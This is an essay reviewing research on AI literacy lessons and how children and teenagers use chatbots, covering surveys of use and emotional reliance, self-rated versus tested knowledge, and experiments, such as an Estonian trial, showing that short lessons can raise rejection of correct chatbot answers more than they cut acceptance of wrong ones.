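# Which Kinds of AI Literacy Education Change How Young People Use Chatbots

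## AI literacy lessons and how young people use chatbots

AI literacy means knowing how artificial intelligence systems work and fail, and being able to use, judge and decline them based on that knowledge. Schools in many countries have begun to teach it, largely in response to chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions and converse in ordinary language. Teachers hope that pupils who take the lessons will use chatbots more sensibly. But schools and researchers mostly judge the lessons by what pupils know or say afterwards, which is easier to find out than what they do. A pupil who writes in a test that chatbots invent facts may still copy out a chatbot's answer that evening without checking it.

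### What the frameworks ask for

In a widely cited 2020 paper, Duri Long and Brian Magerko defined AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and working with it, and using it as a tool at home, online and at work. They listed 17 competencies, including recognising when a device uses AI, knowing what AI does well and badly, and understanding how a system learns from data. The paper appeared more than two years before ChatGPT. In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published a framework for students. It covers four areas (a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design) and sets one competency in each area at each of three levels: understand, apply and create.

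The newest framework comes from the European Commission and the OECD. According to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, they released a draft in May 2025; the final version followed in June 2026. Its four domains are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD*). These domains contain 22 competences (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *AILit Framework*), each based on some mix of knowledge, skills and attitudes. The framework will also inform an AI literacy test in PISA 2029, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds, so it is likely to influence what many countries teach.

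Knowledge, skills and attitudes do not include behaviour. The 2025 draft came close with a competence in judging whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output, but that is still an ability pupils can show when a teacher asks. A target for behaviour would be, for example, that pupils check the sources in a chatbot's answer before they hand in an essay, or that they leave their friends' names out of what they type. A school could teach and test every competence in a framework and still not know whether any pupil's habits had changed.

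### What schools teach now

In *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, Gecker and Bynum (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a teacher training session in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, asked an AI tool to create a world map. The map labelled Egypt "Sopth", spelled Mali "Mail" and put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to any teacher who wants to discourage pupils from over-trusting these tools.

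The demonstration is memorable, but anybody who has seen an atlas can spot the mistakes. A pupil writing an essay faces a harder problem, since a chatbot's false sentences usually read like its true ones. A tool that garbles the lettering in a picture may also name the countries of Africa correctly in text, so the lesson could lead pupils to distrust correct answers. Charleston's own course for middle and high school pupils comes closer to addressing the problem of convincing errors. It takes pupils through asking a chatbot for help with a research paper and shows that the reply may cite studies that do not exist. The course tells pupils always to verify facts. It also warns them against sharing personal information, because companies may store conversations and train on them, and the conversations may leak.

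Chatbot makers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also offer schools training in how to use their tools. Many educators want something broader, and Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". Training in how to use a chatbot has worked if pupils use it more skilfully, but teaching them when not to use one has worked only if they sometimes choose not to.

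Singer's *The lesson of AI literacy class*, published in the New York Times in early 2026, describes a course at a high school in Newark, New Jersey. Two teachers, Mike Taubman and Scott Kern, modelled it on driver education. Students learn to operate AI tools, examine how they work, write rules for their own use and propose rules for everybody else. In the first session, the 18 students compared times when they had scrolled passively through a feed with times when they had chosen what to watch or read. One said she went into "passenger mode" when Spotify's AI picked her music. Kern also limits chatbot use in his history classes, where students read and discuss documents, argue with a chatbot for a few minutes, and then put it away.

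Taubman and Kern concede that the comparison with driving has limits, since chatbots do not yet have the equivalent of seat belts and airbags. The comparison is also limited because learner drivers have to take a road test, in which an examiner watches them drive, and Singer describes no similar test for chatbot use in Newark.

Few pupils get a course this full. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, and 73% said that their school or a teacher had told them that year what they should and should not use AI for in schoolwork. Only 56% had heard from school about using AI safely, and only 51% about how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

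### How many young people use chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 64% used chatbots; 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 47% for fun. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Some parents did not know about this use, as only 51% said that their teenager used chatbots.

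Many children start using chatbots well before 13, the minimum age on the most popular services. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises the October 2026 Common Sense Census, a separate survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. At age 9, 36% of children had used a chatbot or an AI companion, which is a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner. The share was 55% at age 11 and 73% at 13. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage AI users said they enjoyed it "a lot".

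The third large American survey comes from The Jed Foundation (2026), a youth suicide prevention charity. Between October 2025 and April 2026 it surveyed more than 5,500 pupils at 21 schools and school districts that take part in its programmes. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% of these pupils had used a chatbot, but the charity's preliminary figure from July was that four in five had used any type of AI. These figures are inconsistent, since anyone who has used a chatbot has used AI, so the level of use in this sample is uncertain.

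### Why the figures for emotional support differ

On schoolwork the surveys broadly agree that a majority of teenagers use AI for it. On comfort they are far apart.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Ever used a chatbot to get emotional support or advice | 12% of all (18% of chatbot users) |
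| Common Sense Media | Ages 9–17 | March 2026 | Ever use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users (about 32% of all) |
| The Jed Foundation | Middle and high school pupils | Oct 2025–April 2026 | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| The Jed Foundation | The same pupils | The same months | Talk to AI for companionship | More than 10% |

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the question's wording. They cover the same pupils, schools and months, but one share is several times larger than the other. Pupils who used AI *when* they felt bad did not necessarily use it *because* they felt bad. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), the October release, adds "overwhelmed" to the list of feelings and reports a share of more than half. That share would include people like a 17-year-old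 who told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. It would also include a 15-year-old who was frightened of failing a chemistry test and kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, but only his case looks much like seeking comfort.

The gap between Pew and Common Sense Media is harder to explain, but the form of the question probably matters more than the children's ages or how they were recruited. Pew asked a yes-or-no question, while Common Sense Media asked how often and offered "less than once a month" as an answer, which makes it easy to report a single occasion. Without the children who chose that answer, the Common Sense figure falls from 37% of AI users to 23%, or about 20% of all children. "Personal problems" is also broader than "emotional support", since it could include a quarrel over a borrowed jacket. Age cannot explain the gap, because the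 younger children in the Common Sense sample were the least likely to discuss feelings with AI. The gap is wider among teenagers alone, at roughly 35% of all 13- to 15-year-olds and 44% of all 16- to 17-year-olds in the Common Sense sample, compared with Pew's 12%. Recruitment cannot explain it either, since Pew reached teenagers through their parents and, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), so did the firm that ran the Common Sense survey.

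Some of the remainder may be real growth. The Washington Times (2026) reported that surveys by the research organisation RAND found the share of 12- to 21-year-olds who had asked chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Growth at that rate would explain a few points between autumn 2025 and March 2026, but it would not explain twenty.

The Jed Foundation's sample may also be unrepresentative, because its schools had joined a mental health programme and may differ from other schools. But surveying pupils through their schools does not by itself produce a very high figure. In Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students*, about 21% of 39,761 Canadian pupils in Grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or for advice about relationships. The safest reading is that between a tenth and a third of young people have sought this kind of help from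 a chatbot, and that the figure near 60% reflects pupils' mood when they use AI more than their purpose in using it.

### Three behaviours that lessons might change

Reliance means acting on what a chatbot produces, by adopting its answer or following its advice. It becomes a problem for schoolwork when the answer is wrong. Most current lessons address this problem, using examples of AI errors such as invented studies and misspelled maps. Children do need teaching about it, since 42% of those in the Common Sense Media survey believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, and another 23% did not know whether it can.

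A pupil who checks every date in a history essay may still turn to a chatbot for comfort every night. This need not be harmful. Emotional reliance means seeking comfort or company from a chatbot to a degree that displaces people or is hard to stop, which the figures in the table do not measure. Common Sense Media came closer by asking children whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems. Only 5% chose a chatbot, but 14% of those who often felt lonely did. Among children who had discussed feelings with AI, a quarter said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. Neither Gecker and Bynum nor Singer describes a lesson on seeking comfort or company from chatbots.

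Disclosure means telling a chatbot personal facts, feelings or secrets, whether or not the task needs them. Pupils often do this when they want comfort, but they also do it when they paste in a medical letter and ask for a summary. Charleston's course warns against disclosure by explaining what companies may do with conversations. Many children already know about this. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% said that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, though only 24% were certain. A lesson that repeats the fact may change little, and researchers have to measure what pupils type after the lesson separately from what they know.

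### Discernment and general suspicion

Pupils over-rely on a chatbot when they accept wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. Under-reliance is also harmful, because the pupil loses a correct explanation or wastes an hour. A lesson can easily reduce one of these errors by causing the other.

Suppose two classes each judge 20 chatbot answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. Before any teaching, the average pupil in both classes accepts 9 right answers and 7 wrong ones. After a lesson, the average pupil in the first class accepts 9 right answers and 3 wrong ones. In the second class, which had a different lesson, the average pupil accepts 5 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Both lessons reduced over-reliance by the same amount, but only the first improved discernment, the ability to tell good output from bad. The gap between the number of right and wrong answers accepted grew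 from 2 to 6 in the first class. It stayed at 2 in the second, where pupils only became more suspicious of chatbot answers in general. The two lessons would score the same on a test made up entirely of wrong answers. In actual use, the more often chatbots are right, the more right answers the second class's added suspicion would lead them to reject.

### Random assignment and effect size

Even if Newark's 18 students turned out to check chatbots' answers more often than their schoolmates, that would not show that the course worked, because they signed up for it and may already have been more careful. The surveys have the same problem. The Jed Foundation found that pupils who used AI in emotional distress reported poorer mental health, but its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to distress or distressed pupils seek out AI.

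A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the lessons at random. With enough participants, the taught and untaught groups start out alike on average, in caution, loneliness and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the teaching. Assigning individual pupils makes the most of a small sample, but pupils in the same school talk to each other, and the untaught may learn the lesson from the taught. Assigning whole classes or schools makes this less likely and suits the way teachers work. However, classmates resemble one another and share a teacher, so 200 pupils in eight classes provide less information than 200 pupils assigned individually. With only two classes, researchers could not separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the teacher.

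Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. If taught pupils average 13 on a test, untaught pupils average 12 and the spread is 4, then *d* is 0.25. With bell-shaped scores, the average taught pupil would score higher than about 60% of the untaught group, instead of the 50% expected if the lesson did nothing. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales, but it removes the units, so a *d* of 0.25 could come from marks on a quiz about chatbots or from the number of wrong answers that pupils accepted from one.

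## Surveys of AI knowledge and chatbot habits

The easiest way to check whether people who know more about AI use chatbots more sensibly is to measure knowledge and habits in the same people and calculate the correlation. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, negative if they tend to score low, and 0 if there is no straight-line link. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.2 corresponds to 4%.

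Recent studies of AI knowledge and chatbot habits seem to contradict each other. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) found that American students who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to describe careful ways of using chatbots. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear link between Shanghai pupils' ratings of their own literacy and their trust in chatbots. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that students who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for assignments. This result would be encouraging for a teacher who wants pupils to rely on chatbots less. But *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that adults who claimed more technical knowledge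 of AI overestimated their own performance by more.

| Study | Who took part | Measure of AI knowledge | Other measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain | 382 undergraduates at one US university | Self-rating | Students' own account of how they use AI for writing | Higher rating, lower odds of "Dependent" use (odds ratio 0.11) |
| Qiu and colleagues | 152 pupils in Shanghai, mean age 16 | Self-rating | Trust questionnaire | *r* = 0.10, could be chance |
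| Tully and colleagues | 234 undergraduates, mean age 19 | 25-question test | Stated willingness to use AI for assignments | *r* of about −0.23 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 246 adults, then another 245 | Self-rated technical understanding | Estimated score minus actual score on logic problems | *r* = 0.21, then 0.20 |

Only Fernandes and colleagues watched people use a chatbot. The other results in the table are based on what students said they did, would do or felt.

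### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Tully and colleagues tested students on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The average student answered 17 of the 25 questions correctly. The students then read a page written by ChatGPT and rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice and a report on the outbreak of the First World War. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) through 2 (for ideas only) to 5 (submit the text as written). Each extra correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so students who got 20 right gave ratings about half a point lower than those who got 10 right. This difference is modest, and it reflects only what students said they would do, since they did not write the assignments. About 42% failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions, but the result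 held when they were excluded.

Qiu and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire rather than a test. They asked pupils whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence is closely related to my daily life", which a pupil can truthfully endorse without knowing anything about AI. In follow-up interviews with 15 experienced users, most said they understood AI fairly well. When the interviewers asked how it works, the pupils could only describe what it does, for example that "it can chat". Qiu and colleagues concluded that teenagers tend to overestimate their AI literacy.

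That is plausible, but explaining how a chatbot produces its answers is a demanding standard. A pupil who cannot do it may still know that chatbots make things up. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory replies, including invented information, but most of them kept using the chatbot, and many blamed how they had asked. To show how far pupils overrate themselves, researchers would have to compare each pupil's self-rating with that pupil's test score.

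Inaccurate self-ratings can also hide a real link. If some pupils overrate themselves much more than others, their ratings measure knowledge less accurately, and correlations with other measures shrink. The Shanghai study also had only 152 pupils, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.06 and 0.25. This makes the study weak evidence that literacy and trust are unrelated. Self-ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that they did not predict how pupils in a French workshop handled a chatbot.

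### Amount of use and quality of use

The scale that Tully and colleagues used measures how much of an assignment students would hand over to AI. A student who would let AI write an essay and then check its facts themselves scores higher than one who would ask AI for ideas and believe all of them.

Hossain tried to measure how students use chatbots separately from how much they use them, and sorted students into four types by the survey statements they agreed with most strongly. "Strategic" users (34%) plan their use and check the output. "Instrumental" users (31%) ask for help with limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. "Dialogic" users (30%) develop a text in conversation with the chatbot. "Dependent" users (4.5%) hand over the writing and check little. Among students with similar experience of AI and similar beliefs about its usefulness, the odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic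 were about one-ninth as high for each extra point on the seven-point literacy scale.

There are two reasons to discount this apparently very strong link. Only 17 students were Dependent, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 times. The two questionnaires also overlap. One statement in the literacy scale is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and one in the Strategic scale is "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources". Students who see themselves as careful will agree with both, even if they don't check a chatbot's answers in practice.

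The types are also uncertain. Instrumental and Dialogic users gave answers so similar that the two groups are barely distinguishable statistically. About 13% of the students who answered an open question refused to use AI on principle. Hossain reports that these students scored near the bottom on all four scales, which contradicts the paper's claim that every student in the survey scored at least 5 out of 7 on one of them.

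By contrast, the amount students used AI rose most steeply with their belief that it is useful and that they can use it well, and then with their past experience. Once Hossain took both into account, self-rated literacy had no detectable link with how much students relied on AI. If the same holds for literacy taught in lessons, a course could make pupils more careful without reducing the time they spend with chatbots.

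Confusing the amount of AI use with quality can reverse a result. Hossain also asked students to rate the quality of their writing, and Strategic users averaged 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for Dependent users. But the questions asked whether students used AI *to achieve* better quality, so anyone who wrote without AI had to give a low answer. A school that evaluated a course with this questionnaire might conclude that its most dependent students were doing best.

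Tully and colleagues found signs that people who know more about AI are choosier about when to use it. They asked 1,006 members of an online survey panel whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do various tasks. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seem to call for human qualities such as humour or emotion, while people who knew more were keener to use it for other tasks. Choosing suitable tasks for a chatbot is different from noticing when it gets one wrong, so this finding does not yet show discernment.

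### Confidence and skill

Fernandes and colleagues asked American adults to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with the help of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message about each problem. On average they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. They also filled in a questionnaire rating their own AI literacy. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, but their actual scores were no better (*r* = −0.06). Two other parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, were more weakly linked to overestimation, and most of those links could be due to chance.

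In a second experiment, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates, and the results hardly changed. This time 207 people worked without AI, and both they and the people who had it overestimated their scores by nearly four points. The chatbot therefore may not be the cause of the overconfidence. People who think well of their own abilities may give high answers both when asked what they know about AI and when asked how many problems they solved. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But Fernandes and colleagues did not test participants' AI literacy, which they list as a limitation.

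The size of the overestimate also depends on the chatbot. GPT-4o solved between 13 and 14 of the problems on its own. Much stronger models have since replaced it. Someone who guessed 16.5 after working with a chatbot that solves 19 would be underestimating.

The study also measured something closer to discernment by asking participants, after each problem, to rate from 0 to 100 how sure they were of their answer. In the first experiment they averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. If a right and a wrong answer from the same person were picked at random, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who claimed more technical understanding were no better at this, and in the second experiment they were somewhat worse (*r* = −0.21).

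Chatbots may make this kind of misjudgement easy. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) summarises older research in which students mistook material that was easy to read for material they had understood. Chatbot explanations are nearly always easy to read. Pupils may therefore finish an AI course more confident but no more skilled, and asking them how confident they feel cannot show whether their skills have improved.

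### Why the surveys cannot predict what a lesson would do

Suppose a school finds that the pupils who know the most about AI also check chatbots' answers most often. Teaching the other pupils the same facts might make them check more, but the pattern could have other causes.

Using chatbots may itself teach people about AI and make them more careful. All 14 students whom Hossain interviewed had come across invented citations, and students had learned to check mostly by trial and error, not from teachers. Some described depending on AI at first and becoming more careful over several semesters. Being misled by a chatbot may have taught these students something that a lesson about invented citations would not. However, in Tully and colleagues' survey of 401 adults, the more frequent users scored lower on an AI test. Learning through use cannot explain that result, because it would make frequent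 users more knowledgeable.

A third factor, such as general ability, could also affect both AI knowledge and chatbot habits. Students who read widely and write easily may learn more about AI and need a chatbot less. Tully and colleagues partly tested this by giving the same 401 adults a quiz on history, biology, geography and literature. Adults with more general knowledge did better on the AI test (*r* = 0.51) and used AI less (*r* = −0.24), as one would expect if general ability were the cause. But AI knowledge was still linked to lower use after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, attitudes to technology, desire for autonomy and gender, which suggests that general knowledge is not the whole explanation among adults. However, the researchers did not give the quiz to the undergraduates or measure anyone's writing ability. Hossain's comparison of the four types did not account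 for students' grades.

Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who do not understand it, and that their awe makes them want to use it. Adults who knew less about AI did find it more magical, even though they also thought it less capable and feared it more. If this explanation is right, a lesson that makes AI seem less magical might make pupils less eager to use chatbots. But the researchers did not teach participants about AI, so they could not see whether people's eagerness fell as their knowledge grew.

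Even if the whole link were causal, a lesson would probably have a small effect. If a course helped undergraduates like those in the study answer three more of the 25 questions correctly, their willingness to use AI for assignments would fall by an effect size of about 0.2. This generously assumes that facts learned in a short course have as much effect as knowledge built up over years.

### Finding who is at risk and choosing what to measure

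Surveys can still suggest which groups to study more closely. In Shanghai, boys trusted chatbots more than girls did (*d* of about 0.64), a much clearer difference than any Qiu and colleagues found for literacy. At Hossain's university, students whose parents had not attended university relied on AI more, but the difference nearly disappeared once the analysis included experience with AI and belief in its usefulness. A course for these students might do better to discuss when AI is worth using than to assume they know less about it.

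The links are too weak to identify individual students. With a correlation of −0.23, about 57% of students in the bottom half on the AI test would be in the top half for willingness to hand work to AI, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. A teacher who gave extra lessons only to low scorers would miss many of the students most inclined to submit a chatbot's essay.

The surveys are most useful to people planning a trial as a guide to measurement. Researchers can test pupils' knowledge instead of asking them how much they know, and record how sure pupils are of each answer as well as whether it is right. They also need to keep pupils who avoid chatbots in the sample. Qiu and colleagues excluded teenagers who had never used a chatbot, so their results omit any pupil who had learned enough about chatbots to decide never to use one.

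None of these studies measured disclosure or emotional reliance. Both came up in the Shanghai interviews, though most of the pupils used chatbots mainly for schoolwork. One 16-year-old said that if she was unsure of an answer and a chatbot contradicted it, she would definitely believe the chatbot. She also tried not to tell it much about herself because she worried that it might come to influence her emotions.

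## Experiments on whether lessons reduce acceptance of wrong answers

To test whether a lesson changes what pupils accept from a chatbot, researchers have to teach some pupils and not others, show both groups right and wrong answers, and count which ones they accept. Very few researchers have done this in schools. The most direct test is *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), in which some final-year pupils in Estonia read a short text about ChatGPT before solving puzzles with its help. They accepted nearly as many wrong answers as pupils who hadn't read the text, and they rejected more of the right ones.

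### A four-minute text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, and pupils from ten took part. The analysis covered 36 pupils aged 18 or 19, each randomly assigned to one of two texts. The 19 taught pupils read that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of a text. They also read about its main weaknesses, with screenshots of real errors, and tips on using it well. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this. The 17 pupils in the comparison group read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well, and spent less than a minute on it.

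Both groups then worked on eight mathematics competition puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, and four of the solutions were wrong. In one puzzle, pupils had to find the heaviest of several objects, and the chatbot's working gave one object a weight of −200 grams. For each puzzle, pupils said whether they would use the chatbot's recommendation. Those who said no chose from four other answers, which did not include the chatbot's.

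The taught pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the comparison group. That difference (*d* of about 0.25) could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and this larger difference (*d* = 0.78) is less likely to be due to chance. The comparison group accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the taught group did so only 14.5 points more often, so there is no evidence here that the text helped pupils tell right answers from wrong ones.

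The sample of 36 pupils is too small to support firm conclusions. A trial of that size can reliably detect only an effect of about *d* = 0.95 or more, which would be surprisingly large for four minutes of reading. The true effect on over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, so "does not reduce" in the paper's title is stronger than the data allow. The rise in under-reliance could be as small as 2 points or as large as 33.

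The design also has two oddities. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, which removed the hastiest readers from the taught group only. Pupils who decided quickly tended to accept more wrong answers, and those who decided slowly tended to reject more right ones, so the exclusion could have produced part of both differences between the groups. Its effect was probably small, because the two groups took about the same time to decide. The other oddity is the forced choice. A pupil who wanted to work out a puzzle before trusting anybody's answer had to say no, which counted as rejecting the chatbot's answer. Two puzzles account for three-quarters of the rejections of right answers, so the under-reliance figure might have been quite different with other puzzles.

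Pupils who read the longer text were more likely than the comparison group to say they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but no more likely to say they had learned about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known the limitations. They also doubt that the text put pupils off ChatGPT in general, because that should have made them accept fewer wrong answers too. But general suspicion is still the simplest explanation, because the taught pupils did accept fewer wrong answers, by 7 points, and the sample is so small that the true fall could be as large as the 18-point fall for right answers.

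### How a chatbot's accuracy changes a lesson's value

The Estonian trial used answers chosen so that half were wrong. Chatbots are right more than half the time on most schoolwork, and they have improved a great deal since the pupils took part in October 2024. The taught pupils' extra rejections of right answers are therefore a bigger problem than they appear in the trial.

The share of sound decisions is the share of right answers that pupils accept plus the share of wrong answers that they reject, each weighted by how often it comes up. If the chatbot is right a proportion *p* of the time, then

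share of sound decisions = *p* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − over-reliance)

If the chatbot is right half the time, this gives 0.5 × 0.809 + 0.5 × 0.441, or 62.5%, for the Estonian comparison group and 57.2% for the taught group. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and pupils accept and reject answers at the same rates as before, the figures are 77.2% for the comparison group and 62.0% for the taught group. The taught pupils' disadvantage grows from about 5 points to about 15.

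| How often the chatbot is right | Sound decisions, comparison group | Sound decisions, taught group | Sound decisions by someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53.3% | 54.3% | 25% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 50% |
| 75% | 71.7% | 60.2% | 75% |
| 90% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 90% |
| 99% | 80.5% | 63.0% | 99% |

On these figures, the text would help pupils only if the chatbot were right less than about 29% of the time, and nobody would use such a chatbot. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for each wrong one, so a lesson has to reduce over-reliance by nine percentage points for every point it adds to under-reliance, or pupils end up worse off. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the lesson has to reduce over-reliance by 99 points. Lessons that only lower trust therefore do pupils more harm as chatbots get better.

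The calculation uses the measured 7-point fall in over-reliance, which was not statistically significant. Even if the true fall were 27 points, taught pupils would do worse with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, unless the rise in under-reliance were also much smaller than the researchers measured. The calculation also assumes that pupils would not trust the chatbot more as it improved, but they might.

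It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Accepting a wrong dose of a medicine is worse than wasting ten minutes on a puzzle that the chatbot had already solved. But when the chatbot is 90% accurate, the Estonian text is worth reading only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might be true of some medical questions, but it seems unlikely for homework.

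The last column of the table shows that once a chatbot is right more than about 70% of the time, a pupil who accepts everything makes more sound decisions than the comparison group did. This doesn't justify teaching pupils to accept everything, because a pupil who copies every answer learns little from the exercise and will also copy the errors that matter. But it does mean that a lesson in caution has to meet a high standard. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a pupil who rejects only one right answer in 20 still has to catch 45% of the wrong ones to do as well as a pupil who accepts everything. Outside an experiment, pupils can also check an answer before deciding, which the Estonian pupils could not do. Checking takes time, but it lets pupils question a right answer without rejecting it.

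*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same trade-off with more accurate advice. The experiment tested different ways of displaying AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 30% of the advice, and two-thirds of what they overrode was correct. The display affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad. With one display, they caught 43.8% of the errors and followed 67.8% of the correct advice; with another, they caught 35.4% and followed 77.4%. By the formula above, the more sceptical group made sound decisions 62% of the time and the more trusting group 67%.

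Some students reject too many of a chatbot's answers even without a lesson. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes a field study in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In 46 of about 315 attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrong, while in only 13 they answered wrong because they followed an incorrect one. A lesson built around chatbots' mistakes, such as the misspelled map that Gecker and Bynum saw teachers using in Charleston, would have addressed the less common error in that group.

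### Short texts and warnings tested on adults

The Estonian result surprised Puppart and Aru because two earlier experiments had reduced over-reliance with short texts. In 2021 Chiang and Yin cautioned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel gave university students a five-minute text on AI, which reduced under-reliance as well. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot. Unlike a general list of weaknesses, Chiang and Yin's caution also identifies the cases that need care, so readers can act on it without doubting everything.

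Explaining what chatbots are seems less effective. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 604 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained how chatbots work as machines, and the others presented them as tools or as companions. The adults then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta on about 75% of questions, and this hardly varied with the video.

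The machine video's one effect was to make people less likely to accept replies that contradicted themselves. Half of Theta's replies did so, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of these replies, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that the video made viewers more vigilant. But the contradictory replies were right as often as the consistent ones, so any extra vigilance could not help viewers identify the right answers in this experiment. It might help more with a real chatbot if contradictions there are a sign of error, but it would not help with a fluent and consistent false answer. Participants agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend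 to get wrong.

A warning can also appear next to the answer itself. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this on 400 American adults. They answered two hard questions from the law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer ("Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"), with the chatbot's less certain words highlighted in red, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the explanation.

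The three changes tended to make people rely less on the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer made people better at following good advice while ignoring bad advice, and only on the law school questions. Bo and colleagues compared three changes on two tasks in several ways, so this one improvement could be due to chance. The disclaimer also did not detectably raise the number of law school questions people answered correctly. Across the experiment, participants tended to gain more confidence after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one. This would make the error hard to correct, since people who feel surer of an answer have less reason to check it.

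*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports the most favourable result for a warning. Among 419 adults, those who had seen a warning rated a chatbot's invented or distorted answers as less accurate than other participants did, but did not rate its genuine answers significantly lower. A school would want this effect, but the participants only rated the answers and said whether they would like, dislike or share them. They did not have to use the answers for a task, and they saw the warning just before rating them rather than in a lesson a week earlier. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears under every reply.

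### A workshop with practice in France

Before testing a lesson that had pupils do more than read, a French team, Abdelghani and colleagues, watched middle-school pupils use ChatGPT on six science problems. The pupils produced accurate and thorough explanations in only about half of the tasks. According to AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap*, which summarises the study, the 63 pupils judged 71% of the replies that experts considered poor to be clear and useful. Only 22% of the pupils asked a follow-up question. Those with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at distinguishing good prompts (the messages users type) from vague ones.

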